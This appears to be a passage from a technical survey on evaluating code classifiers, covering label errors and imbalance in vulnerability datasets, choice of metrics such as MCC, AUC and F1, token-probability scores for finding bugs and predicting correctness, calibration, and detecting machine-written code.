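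Zhang and Chen isolated much of the effect of labels by keeping a trained model fixed. They trained LineVul, a detector built on CodeBERT, on the original BigVul and then scored it on a corrected test set with the same threshold of 0.5.

| Test set | Vulnerable share | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 5.6% | 0.985 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.965 |
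| Corrected labels | 2.9% | 0.968 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.960 |
| Corrected, without the overturned functions | 2.9% | 0.987 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.971 |

ROC AUC fell by only 0.005, while precision almost halved and MCC dropped by 0.25. The overturned functions make up only 2% to 3% of the negatives, so ranking them very high lowers AUC only slightly. But LineVul flags so few safe functions that the overturned ones make up most of its false alarms.

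Wrong labels caused the largest part of the fall in precision. At a prevalence of 2.9%, LineVul's original recall and false positive rate would give a precision of 0.83. Its precision was 0.76 on the corrected set without the functions whose labels were overturned, and the difference probably comes from the removal of duplicates and unresolved cases. Adding the functions with overturned labels back as negatives lowers precision to 0.47.

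Croft and colleagues found the same pattern by checking labels by hand. They tested models on functions that were all labelled vulnerable, so precision was necessarily 100% before they corrected the labels. After the correction, precision was 29% lower for Devign, 50% lower for BigVul and 80% lower for D2A, a set labelled with the help of a static analysis tool. Recall barely changed.

Exact copies of training functions in the test set seem to matter less, at least in BigVul. If a detector finds 81% of the flaws, as LineVul did, and 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions are copies, it still finds 78% of the others even if it finds every copy. Near-copies could have a larger effect, because developers often fix the same flaw in several functions in one commit. Ding and colleagues found functions from such commits on both sides of the random splits, but they didn't measure how much this raised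 the scores.

The effect of splitting the data by date is the least certain, because none of these studies compares a random split with a date-based one on otherwise identical data. The best available evidence is a test on newer code.

### Newer code and balanced training

Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models in *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, a study they call RevisitVD. They split PrimeVul by date within each type of vulnerability. They also collected 25,536 functions from commits made between October 2023 and October 2024, after the training cut-offs of nearly all the models.

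They trained five small models both on the full, skewed training set and on a version balanced by randomly removing most of the safe functions. Both test sets stayed skewed. The table shows the results for PDBERT, which did best. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe functions that the model correctly labels as safe. The MCC values are calculated from the published rates.

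| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed | PrimeVul | 96.8% | 57.9% | 41.5% | 16.6% | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Balanced | PrimeVul | 76.9% | 78.3% | 9.6% | 79.8% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Skewed | Newer code | 97.6% | 51.9% | 100% | 3.9% | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Balanced | Newer code | 81.5% | 71.3% | 8.0% | 60.5% | 0.14 | 0.17 |

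On PrimeVul, the model trained on skewed data found 115 of the 694 vulnerable functions, with 162 false alarms. After balanced training, it found 554, with about 5,200 false alarms. Li and colleagues prefer balanced training and use balanced accuracy as their main measure. F1 is higher after skewed training, a result they consider misleading, and MCC is nearly the same for both.

The two training methods may differ mainly in where they place the threshold. If PDBERT's scores followed the same kind of normal distributions as the example detector's, the two results on PrimeVul would correspond to ROC AUCs of about 0.85 and 0.87. A team could then get most of the effect of balanced training by lowering the threshold of the model trained without balancing.

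Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points on the newer code for the models with balanced training. Recall fell for all five, but their accuracy rose because they flagged fewer safe functions.

The drop doesn't measure the effect of time alone. The newer functions come from a different mix of projects, and Li and colleagues labelled a function vulnerable whenever a security commit changed it. The same rule produced many of BigVul's wrong labels. A model that correctly classified a mislabelled function as safe would lose recall.

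Larger models didn't do better when Li and colleagues simply asked them whether a function was vulnerable. On the newer code, GPT-4o Mini found 74% of the vulnerable functions but also flagged 49% of the safe ones, which gives a precision of 3.8%. CodeLlama-13B flagged every function. On the most recent functions, GPT-5 Mini did better than GPT-4o Mini but didn't beat most of the fine-tuned models.

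### Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions

Security patches often change only a line or two, so Ding and colleagues also tested models on 564 pairs of vulnerable functions and their patched versions. The two versions in each pair share at least 80% of their text. A model gets a pair right only if it flags the vulnerable version and not the patched one. It gets the pair wrong if it flags both, neither, or only the patched one.

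After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2 got 2.3% of the pairs right and labeled both functions safe in 88%. GPT-4, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, got 12.9% right and labeled both functions vulnerable in 54%. Random guessing got 22.7% right, so Ding and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 did no better than guessing.

*A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) shows that this comparison is too harsh. A detector that flags each function at random with probability p gets p(1 − p) of the pairs right and reverses the same share. Subtracting the reversed share from the correct share therefore gives guessing a score of 0 for any p. GPT-4 reversed 8.3% of the pairs, so its net score was 4.6 points, slightly above guessing.

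The net score equals informedness, which is recall minus the false positive rate. Recall is the share of pairs in which the model flags the vulnerable function, and the false positive rate is the share in which it flags the patched one. Pairs in which it flags both functions count toward both rates, so they cancel in the subtraction.

Cichoń and Dmitruk gave seven models the same 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The MCC values in the table are calculated from the outcome shares they published.

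| Model | Right | Reversed | Both flagged | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25% | 4% | 53% | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% | 2% | 53% | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 5% | 67% | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11% | 2% | 82% | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 11% | 44% | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10% | 3% | 41% | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 6% | 67% | 0.61 | 0.03 |

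GPT-5.2 has the highest F1 by a small margin because it flags almost every function. Flagging every function would give the same F1 of 0.67 on this test. Across six sets of pairs, F1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the share of pairs in which a model flagged both functions, but only 0.16 with the share of pairs it got right.

The pair test is harder than scanning a repository because every safe function in it closely resembles a vulnerable one. The false positive rates it implies, 57% for Grok 4.3 and 84% for GPT-5.2, therefore don't predict how often the models would flag ordinary functions. Some flaws also can't be recognised without seeing the code that calls the function.

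Models can do much better when given more than a single prompt. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a 2026 system in which several AI agents first describe how the code should behave. It got 64% of 435 PrimeVul pairs right, compared with about 22% for the best single untuned model on any of the published sets.

### Other results from 2026

Specialised detectors also score much lower on the newer sets. *SAGE* (2026), a method for building detectors from open language models, reached an MCC of 0.79 on BigVul but 0.24 on PrimeVul, both records at the time. Its best MCC on PreciseBugs, a benchmark of previously unseen flaws, was 0.12, still higher than Claude Opus 4.5's.

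If SAGE's false positive rate was as low as LineVul's, the smaller share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul would not explain most of SAGE's drop in MCC from BigVul to PrimeVul. A detector with LineVul's original true and false positive rates on BigVul would see its MCC fall only from 0.85 to 0.79 at PrimeVul's share of vulnerable functions.

On the merged VulValidate set, CodeT5 was the best of five fine-tuned detectors, with an MCC of 0.40 and an AUC of 0.91. It found 40% of the vulnerable functions, and 45% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. LineVul had an AUC of 0.84 but found only 17% of the vulnerable functions.

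Some researchers now account for the rarity of positives when choosing measures. *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of models that predict which commits introduce vulnerabilities, reports MCC and the area under the precision-recall curve, and uses that area to decide which version of each model to keep.

### Remedies for imbalance in training

When most training functions are safe, a model can reduce its average error by fitting mainly the safe ones. Guo and colleagues tested seven remedies with CodeBERT and a related model, GraphCodeBERT, on nine data sets. Three changed the training data by removing safe functions, duplicating vulnerable ones or adding copies of them with renamed variables. Three changed the training loss, and one adjusted the threshold after training.

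Different remedies improved different measures. Focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the model finds hard, was best for precision. Mean false error and class-balanced loss, which give more weight to the vulnerable class, were best for recall. For F1, Guo and colleagues recommend random over-sampling, which duplicates vulnerable functions. Removing safe functions at random did worst because it left some small projects with too little training data.

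The QEMU part of Devign, where 43% of functions are vulnerable, is the clearest example because its test set is large. The scores are for CodeBERT, and the MCC values are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Remedy | Precision | Recall | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 41% | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Random over-sampling | 62% | 49% | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Focal loss | 93% | 10% | 0.17 | 0.22 |
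| Mean false error loss | 55% | 71% | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Class-balanced loss | 55% | 76% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

F1 ranges from 0.17 to 0.64, while MCC stays between 0.22 and 0.30. The remedies mostly changed how many functions CodeBERT flagged and did little to help it separate vulnerable functions from safe ones. Flagging every function in this test would give an F1 of 0.60.

The evidence for over-sampling is mixed. In the published results, it has the highest F1, alone or tied, in 6 of the 18 combinations of model and data set. It raised F1 in 10 of the 16 combinations where Guo and colleagues tried it and lowered F1 in 4. Several test sets contain fewer than ten vulnerable functions, so detecting one more or one fewer can reverse a result.

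Ding and colleagues tried a similar remedy on PrimeVul, where safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones by about 32 to 1. Giving vulnerable functions 40 times as much weight in training raised UniXcoder's F1 from 0.21 to 0.26. But its VD-S, the share of vulnerable functions missed at a false positive rate of 0.5%, fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%.

### Rebalancing the test set

Randomly removing safe functions from a skewed test set raises precision, F1 and MCC without improving the detector. Resampling the training data does change the detector, and a test on untouched data can show whether the change helped.

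In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) tested six general-purpose models and their own specialised detector, Defense-LLM, on 150 functions. The published rates imply that 78 of these were vulnerable. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the safe functions as vulnerable, and Defense-LLM flagged 9.7%. The next table keeps the recall and false positive rate of two of the models fixed and changes only the share of functions that are vulnerable.

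| Model | Vulnerable share | Precision | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-LLM | 52% (the test set) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Defense-LLM | 1% | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% (the test set) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

A team that expected nine in ten of Defense-LLM's flags to be right would find that fewer than one in ten were. The comparison between the models is also less certain than it looks, because Defense-LLM's developers ran the test and their model wrongly flagged only about 4 fewer of the 72 safe functions than the best general-purpose model did.

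Researchers who resample should split the data first. If they duplicate vulnerable functions before splitting, copies of the same function can land in both the training and test sets, which recreates the leakage that Ding and colleagues found in BigVul. The validation set used to choose the threshold should also keep its natural class ratio, because a threshold tuned on balanced data will usually flag too many functions in real code.

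## Can a model's own token probabilities pick out faulty or machine-written code?

Token probabilities give some evidence of whether code is faulty, but plain perplexity usually predicts faults poorly. Scores based on a program's least probable tokens tend to do better, and comparing several programs a model writes for the same task often does better still. Even a score that ranks programs well can greatly overstate how often they are correct. Spotting machine-written code is harder, because perplexity also varies with the programming language and the model that calculates it.

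### Perplexity as a score

Researchers normally calculate perplexity over a large test collection, but they can also calculate it for a single line, function or file. ROC AUC and MCC then measure how well this score identifies faulty or machine-written code, just as they do for a vulnerability detector.

Whether to flag high or low perplexity depends on which class is positive. A bug finder flags code with high perplexity, on the theory that unusual code is more often wrong. A detector of machine-written code flags low perplexity, because a model mostly generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. Reversing the direction turns an AUC of 0.30 into 0.70, so researchers should choose the direction before they see the results.

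Perplexity averages over every token, but a score can also use only the lowest token probability. Another option is entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position, whichever token actually comes next:

entropy = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The entropy is 1 bit if the model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and 0.08 bits if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01.

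### Surprising lines and bugs

*On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (Ray, Hellendoorn and colleagues, 2015) tested whether token probabilities can pick out buggy lines in ten Java projects. The researchers collected 8,296 commits whose messages contained words such as "bug" or "fix", and labelled the lines those commits deleted as buggy. They scored each line by its average surprisal (negative log probability) in bits per token, using an n-gram model with an added memory of token sequences from the same file.

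Buggy lines had higher scores on average, especially when the fix was small. The table gives the gap as an effect size (Cohen's d), the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation. Under the normal-distribution assumption used for the example detector, d determines the AUC.

| Largest fix included (deleted lines per file) | Extra cost of buggy lines (bits per token) | Effect size | Approximate AUC |
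|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 to 1.80 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 1.41 to 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.13 to 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.26 | 0.57 |

Ray and colleagues suggest that larger commits also delete ordinary lines only indirectly related to the bug. Vulnerability data sets built from security patches have the same labelling problem.

Buggy lines are also very rare. The study compared 88,058 of them with 58.4 million unchanged lines, so they made up 0.15% of the total. With the effect size of 0.26, a threshold that flags 5% of clean lines would find about 8% of buggy ones. Only one flagged line in 400 would be buggy, and MCC would be 0.006.

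Ray and colleagues therefore measured how much reading the score saves. They plotted the share of bugs found against the share of lines read, starting with the highest-scoring lines, and calculated the area under the first part of the curve. The plain score was only 17% better than a random order for a reader who inspects 5% of the lines, but nearly twice as good for one who inspects 20%.

Much of the weakness of the early results came from lines that are always unusual, such as declarations that introduce new names. Ray and colleagues adjusted for this by comparing each line only with lines of the same syntactic type and giving more weight to types that had contained more bugs in the past. The area at 5% then rose to more than twice the random value, and the score performed about as well as two established bug-finding tools, FindBugs and PMD.

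The score can identify a bug when the faulty line is less predictable than the corrected one, but it can fail when the reverse is true. In a Facebook software kit for Android, a line that wrongly reset a value to null scored 6.07 bits per token, while the corrected line scored 1.95 because it followed a pattern already present in the file. In another project, a programmer copied a statement and forgot to change a variable name. The faulty line scored low because it resembled existing code, and the correction raised the score by 5.75 bits.

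*Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) replaced the n-gram model with a neural network that predicts one character at a time. Its test set had 10,902 buggy and 10,902 clean lines. On a balanced set like this, a score that flags 8% of buggy lines and 5% of clean ones has a precision of about 62%. If buggy lines were as rare as they are in the Java projects, the same score would have a precision of 0.25%.

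### Larger models as bug finders

Yang, Kolak and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Unnaturalness for Automated Program Repair*, tested the same idea with three larger models on 395 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs with tests. They hid each line of a file in turn and measured its entropy given the code before and after it. Because developers rarely look at more than a few suggestions, they counted how often a faulty line ranked first or in the top five.

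| Method | Faulty line first (of 395 bugs) | Faulty line in the first five |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy from Code Llama | 5 | 41 |
| Entropy from StarCoder | 9 | 55 |
| Entropy from InCoder | 38 | 116 |
| Test-based ranking | 24 | 94 |
| Test-based ranking, reordered by InCoder entropy | 55 | 141 |
| LLMAO, a trained bug locator | 87 | 149 |
| LLMAO, reordered by InCoder entropy | 81 | 151 |

The test-based method ranks lines by how often failing and passing tests run them. It often gives several lines the same score, and entropy helps break these ties. Entropy added almost nothing to LLMAO, which already uses a language model. InCoder was the smallest of the three models but did best, probably because its training focused on filling gaps in code.

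These results may overstate performance on new code, because the bugs and their fixes are public and the models may have seen the corrected files in training. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to repair one of the bugs, it also identified the commit that had fixed that bug.

The study also scored patches, which are proposed code changes, by how much they lowered the entropy of the code they replaced. The 1,290 patches that passed the available tests included one correct patch for each of 197 bugs. The entropy score ranked the correct patch first for 127 bugs, compared with 85 for Shibboleth, an existing patch-ranking tool.

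A second experiment used the same score to classify 2,147 patches as correct or incorrect. Yang and colleagues reported a precision of 0.90, against 0.76 for the rival tool Panther. But the published rates aren't consistent with a single set of patches.

| | Correct patches accepted | Incorrect patches rejected | Published precision | Share of correct patches implied by the rates | Precision if 56% are correct |
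|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy score | 76.0% | 62.4% | 0.90 | 82% | 0.72 |
| Panther | 75.7% | 69.6% | 0.76 | 56% | 0.76 |

Panther and the entropy score accept nearly the same share of correct patches, but Panther rejects more of the incorrect ones, so it would have higher precision on the same mix of patches. The entropy score's lead seems to come from a test in which most patches were correct.

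### Bugs that the model has already seen

A model can assign high probability to a bug that many programmers have copied. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Model See, Model Do?* using 16,899 pairs of buggy Java statements and their fixes. They searched for both versions in Stack v2, the main source of training code for the models they tested, and found neither for 67% of the pairs.

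For each pair of buggy and fixed code, they checked which version had the better score. An uninformative score would favour the fix half the time. This measure resembles AUC, but it compares each fix only with its own bug, which removes the effect of differences between projects and types of statement. The table shows how often each score favoured the fix for StarCoder2-7B, an open code model.

| In the training data | Perplexity | Lowest token probability |
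|---|---|---|
| Neither version | 57% | 76% |
| Both versions | 51% | 73% |
| Only the fix | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 78% |

Perplexity partly reflects how familiar the code is to the model, and it gives the buggy version a lower score than the correct one when only the buggy version was in the training data. The lowest token probability is more robust. It can also separate code with equal perplexity. For example, the two ten-token lines both had a perplexity of 1.60, but their lowest token probabilities were 0.01 and 0.60.

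Perplexity also favoured the bug in this situation for SmolLM3, another open model, but apparently not for a third, Mellum-4B. The Mellum result is doubtful because perplexity favoured the fix in 58% of the bug-only pairs, while the geometric mean of the token probabilities favoured it in 47%. Perplexity is one divided by that geometric mean, so the two measures must always favour the same version.

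A model can score well on existing code and still fail to write the correct version. When Al-Kaswan and colleagues asked the models to complete the code, the output matched the buggy line far more often than the fix, whatever the training data contained.

### Will a generated program pass its tests?

A model's probabilities for its own output could help a developer decide which programs to check. Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, had models complete single lines in real Python projects and ran the projects' tests. Overall, 33% of GPT-3.5's completions passed, compared with 52% of those with an average token probability above 90%. The average therefore helps somewhat in identifying working code, but a developer who read it as the probability that the code is correct would be far too confident.

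In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compared many scores on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. The next table shows the AUC for 1,055 Python problems from LiveCodeBench. For the "agreement" score, the model writes ten more programs for the same problem, and another language model judges how many would behave like the original.

| Model | Pass rate | AUC of perplexity | AUC of lowest token probability | AUC of agreement |
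|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 51% | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | 56% | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 67% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

Perplexity was little better than guessing for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model. AUC doesn't depend on prevalence, so the rarity of wrong programs can't explain this directly. Nearly every token may look plausible in the programs the model still gets wrong. However, the study covered five models from two companies, which is too few to separate the effect of ability from other differences in training.

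Perplexity did worse in the other languages, with an AUC of 0.55 to 0.64 in Java and 0.53 to 0.68 in SQL. Agreement scores did best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but they require many more model calls. Among scores that use only one program, the most reliable was based on the position with the highest entropy.

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) also focuses on a few tokens, because one wrong operator can break a whole program. It averaged the entropy of only the five most uncertain positions. With Qwen3-14B, an open model, this score matched the best existing method that needs several generated programs, with less than a third of the computation. The average AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.80 after adding two more scores, one for agreement between the model's written plans and one for how often the program passed tests that the model wrote.

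Comments need to be treated separately from code. When the researchers calculated the entropy score from code tokens alone, its AUC was 0.72. From comment tokens alone it was 0.38, which means correct programs tended to have slightly higher comment entropy than wrong ones.

High entropy doesn't always mark the tokens that matter, because a position can have high entropy simply when several variable names would work equally well. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found that selecting high-entropy positions was not enough to predict correctness, and that low-entropy parts of a program can also carry useful signals. Its method uses a separate network, trained to read the model's internal values across the whole program. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) instead compares programs written by several models,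 which can reveal an error that one model makes repeatedly.

### When wrong programs become the rare class

In these studies the positive class is usually "correct". Reviewers want to find the wrong programs, which become the minority as models improve. The next table uses an invented score that flags half of the wrong programs and a fifth of the correct ones. Under the normal-distribution assumption, its AUC would be 0.72, which is typical of the scores above.

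| Pass rate | Accepted programs that are correct | Flagged programs that are wrong | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | 85% | 0.28 |
| 60% | 71% | 63% | 0.32 |
| 90% | 94% | 22% | 0.21 |

At a pass rate of 90%, precision for "correct" is 94%, compared with 90% from accepting every program without a check. About four in five of the flagged programs are correct.

AUPRC also tends to rise with the share of correct programs. These are the results of the five-position entropy score for Qwen3-14B in *Code Is More Than Text*, with "correct" as the positive class:

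| Benchmark | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| APPS, introductory problems | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| APPS, interview problems | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| MBPP | 0.57 | 0.62 |

HumanEval has by far the highest AUPRC but a lower AUC than either set of APPS problems. For another model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the score had an AUPRC of 0.83 on HumanEval but an AUC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. AUC stays the same if researchers swap the positive and negative classes and reverse the score. A study that uses AUPRC should treat incorrect programs as the positive class when those are the ones people need to find.

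### Good ranking with wrong probabilities

A score is calibrated if about 70% of the programs given a probability of 0.7 are correct, and likewise for every other value. Calibration matters when a team uses the number itself, for example to skip reviewing any program scored above 0.95.

Researchers often measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the programs into bins by stated probability, calculate the gap between the average probability and the actual share of correct programs in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of programs in its bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one.

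Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 60 are correct. The first score in the table gives every correct program 0.99 and every wrong one 0.95. The second gives all 100 programs 0.60.

| | AUC | ECE | Brier score | MCC at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 for correct programs, 0.95 for wrong ones | 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 0.60 for every program | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

The first score ranks the programs perfectly, and a threshold of 0.97 would give it an MCC of 1, but its probabilities are badly wrong. The second has a perfect ECE but is useless for choosing which programs to review. Spiess and colleagues therefore also report the Brier skill score, which measures improvement over always predicting the pass rate. It is −0.50 for the first score and 0 for the second.

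Spiess and colleagues tested the average token probability from GPT-3.5 on several tasks. They then rescaled it with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to programs whose correctness is known.

| Task | Pass rate | ECE before rescaling | Skill score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python functions | 72% | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| HumanEval, short Python functions | 65% | 0.23 | −0.02 |
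| DyPyBench, lines in real projects | 33% | 0.46 | +0.08 |
| Defects4J, one-line repairs | 19% | 0.73 | −0.03 |

The original ECE rises steadily as the pass rate falls. The stated probabilities appear to have stayed between about 0.8 and 0.9 on every task, so the error was smallest where GPT-3.5 succeeded most often. On MBPP the score had no skill despite its low error. Of the four scores, only the one on DyPyBench had any skill after rescaling, although its error was much larger than on MBPP.

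On DyPyBench, rescaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.46 to 0.04. Rescaling with a single rising logistic curve can correct the probabilities, but it keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change.

The correction may also fail on a different kind of task. Spiess and colleagues used another score, the probability of the whole output. They fitted a curve for it on line completion and applied that curve to function writing. The average skill score was −1.28, compared with 0.12 for curves fitted on function writing itself. A team therefore needs test results from its own kind of task, and the study found that fitting a useful curve could take more than 64 examples.

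### Uncertainty in defect classifiers

*Understanding Software Defect Prediction* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a classifier's average uncertainty can indicate how well it performs. It covers 16 conventional classifiers, such as logistic regression and decision trees, on 36 defect data sets. These classifiers use measurements such as module size and don't predict tokens, but the same question applies to language models.

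The study used five measures of uncertainty, including entropy and the probability of the more likely class. They gave very similar results because, with only two classes, they carry almost the same information. Lower uncertainty was associated with a lower false positive rate (rank correlation of about 0.48) and a higher AUC (about 0.44). The correlation was only about 0.13 for MCC and close to zero for F1.

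The link between average uncertainty and the false positive rate may partly reflect how common defects are. On a project with few defects, a classifier gives most modules a low defect probability, so its average uncertainty and false positive rate are both low even if it finds few of the defects. Average uncertainty is therefore a poor substitute for measuring MCC on labelled modules.

Good performance didn't guarantee calibration either. Classifiers with a higher AUC had a somewhat lower ECE, but the correlation was only −0.26. ECE also didn't reflect some serious errors. A decision tree and logistic regression had almost the same ECE, 0.195 and 0.192, but their average negative log-probabilities of the true label were 4.42 and 0.55. The exponential of this average is perplexity. Always predicting 50% would score 0.69. The tree's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so each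 mistake raised its average sharply.

Some of these relationships changed when Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on one project and tested it on another. Of the 45 correlations they compared in each of three collections of data sets, 15 reversed direction in AEEEM, 5 in PROMISE and 2 in NASA. Most reversals involved calibration. A team that moves a classifier to a new project should recheck its probabilities.

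### Telling machine-written code from human code

A detector of machine-written code can use a file's average perplexity or how much perplexity varies between lines. Kotti and colleagues cite research showing that perplexity varies less from line to line in code from language models than in human code. For example, a file whose three lines average 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 bits of surprisal per token is more typical of a model than one whose lines average 1.0, 1.2 and 3.8, though both files average 2.0.

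As with vulnerability detectors, precision depends on the share of files that are machine-written. The next table assumes an AUC of 0.80, normally distributed scores and a threshold that flags 5% of human-written files. Under these assumptions, the detector flags 32% of machine-written files.

| Share of files written by a model | Flagged files that are machine-written | Unflagged files that are human | MCC |
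|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 99% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 42% | 93% | 0.31 |
| 50% | 87% | 58% | 0.35 |
| 61% | 91% | 47% | 0.32 |

The last row uses a GitHub figure, cited by Spiess and colleagues, that models wrote up to 61% of the code in some settings in early 2023. At that share, most flagged files are machine-written, but an unflagged file is also slightly more likely to be machine-written than human-written. If few students used a model for an exercise, nearly every accusation based on the same detector would be wrong.

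Scores can differ as much between programming languages, such as shell and Java, as between human and machine authors. Suppose machine-written code in each language scores 1.19 standard deviations below human code, which gives the AUC of 0.80, and human Java scores 1.19 standard deviations below human shell scripts. Human Java and machine-written shell scripts would then have the same average score, and a threshold that flags 5% of human shell scripts as machine-written would flag 32% of human Java files. Setting a separate threshold for each language avoids this error. Pooling the languages in one test can also give a misleading AUC.

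Detection also depends on which model scores the code. A program is probable under the model that wrote it, but another model may have learned to solve the same task differently. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, the trained model gave program X a probability of 0.90 and program Y, which was equally correct, only 0.02. If another model wrote Y, a detector using the trained model's probabilities would tend to classify it as human-written. The AUC may therefore be lower for code of unknown origin than in a test where the same model wrote and scored the code.

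Human code can also have very low perplexity. A study cited by Kotti and colleagues found that low perplexity often indicates memorised text, including documentation, licences and program logic. A human-written function that appears in many repositories may therefore look more machine-written than a program a model has just produced.

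## How should the measures be reported together?

A report on a code classifier should give its ROC AUC, the confusion matrix at one threshold, and the MCC, precision and recall at that threshold. It should also state how common the positive class is in the test set and in the code the classifier will check. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts tokens rather than how well it classifies code, so it belongs in a separate table with the pass rate. Most published papers report only some of this, and some systems don't produce the data needed to calculate every measure.

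### What papers report now

F1 is the most common measure in two reviews of published work. Destefanis and colleagues found it in 61 of the 97 defect-prediction experiments they reviewed (62.9%), ahead of AUC (54.6%), recall (53.6%) and precision (44.3%). Fewer than 20% reported MCC. In 58 experiments, at least one reported measure had a fixed value for random guessing. The other 39 (about 40%) had none, so readers can't easily tell whether those classifiers beat chance. At least 12 experiments reported both AUC and MCC, because the two measures appeared 70 times in total across at most 58 experiments.

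In *Direction for Detection*, Ristea, McFadden and colleagues surveyed 87 highly cited papers on detecting vulnerabilities with machine learning. Of these, 68 reported F1, seven reported ROC AUC and two reported AUPRC. Researchers often justified their choice of measure by calling it standard or popular, and many gave no reason. Two teams did consider whether missed vulnerabilities or false alarms are worse, and they reached opposite answers. One used F2, a version of F1 that gives more weight to recall, and the other used F0.5, which gives more weight to precision.

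Devign appeared in 27 of the papers and BigVul in 17. Flagging every function as vulnerable gives an F1 of about 0.62 on Devign, where 45% of functions are vulnerable, and 0.11 on BigVul, so an F1 means little without the name of the data set and its share of vulnerable functions. Published F1 scores on each of the three most popular data sets show no significant upward trend over the years, though teams prepared and split the data in different ways.

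Neither review covers the newest work. The audit ends in 2023, and the survey includes only papers available by September 2024 that had already attracted many citations.

### What each kind of system allows

The measures that a researcher can calculate depend on what the system outputs.

| System | Output | Available measures | Unavailable measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code generator | Programs and token probabilities | Bits per character, pass rate | Classification measures |
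| Classifier with scores | A score for each item | AUC, AUPRC, and MCC, precision and recall at a threshold | None, if every item has a label |
| Model that answers only yes or no | One decision for each item | One confusion matrix, with MCC, precision and recall | AUC and AUPRC |
| Agent that files bug reports | A list of suspected bugs | Precision | Recall, false positive rate, MCC, AUC |

Computing bits per character requires the probabilities a model assigns to existing text, which many commercial services don't return. For those models, a researcher can report only the pass rate. Readers need to know how many tasks a pass rate covers. On the 164 tasks of HumanEval, a pass rate of 80% has a 95% interval of about six points either way, so a five-point gap between two models may be due to chance.

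A model that answers only yes or no gives one point on the ROC plot. The area under the straight lines from this point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) is (1 + informedness) / 2, so reporting it as AUC adds no information beyond recall and the false positive rate. A curve with more points needs a score, such as the model's probability for the word "yes". If the service doesn't provide probabilities, a researcher can ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers. Ten repetitions allow only 11 different scores, so the curve is coarse.

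### Agents that file bug reports

An agent that searches a repository and files bug reports has no natural count of true negatives, and usually nobody knows how many bugs it missed. Reviewers can still check each report, which gives precision.

Anthropic (2026) publishes such counts for the vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026 the models had produced 37,966 candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. This share is the precision of the reviewed findings, although Anthropic calls it the "true positive rate", which normally means recall. It does not show that the models miss only 6% of vulnerabilities, because it does not take misses into account.

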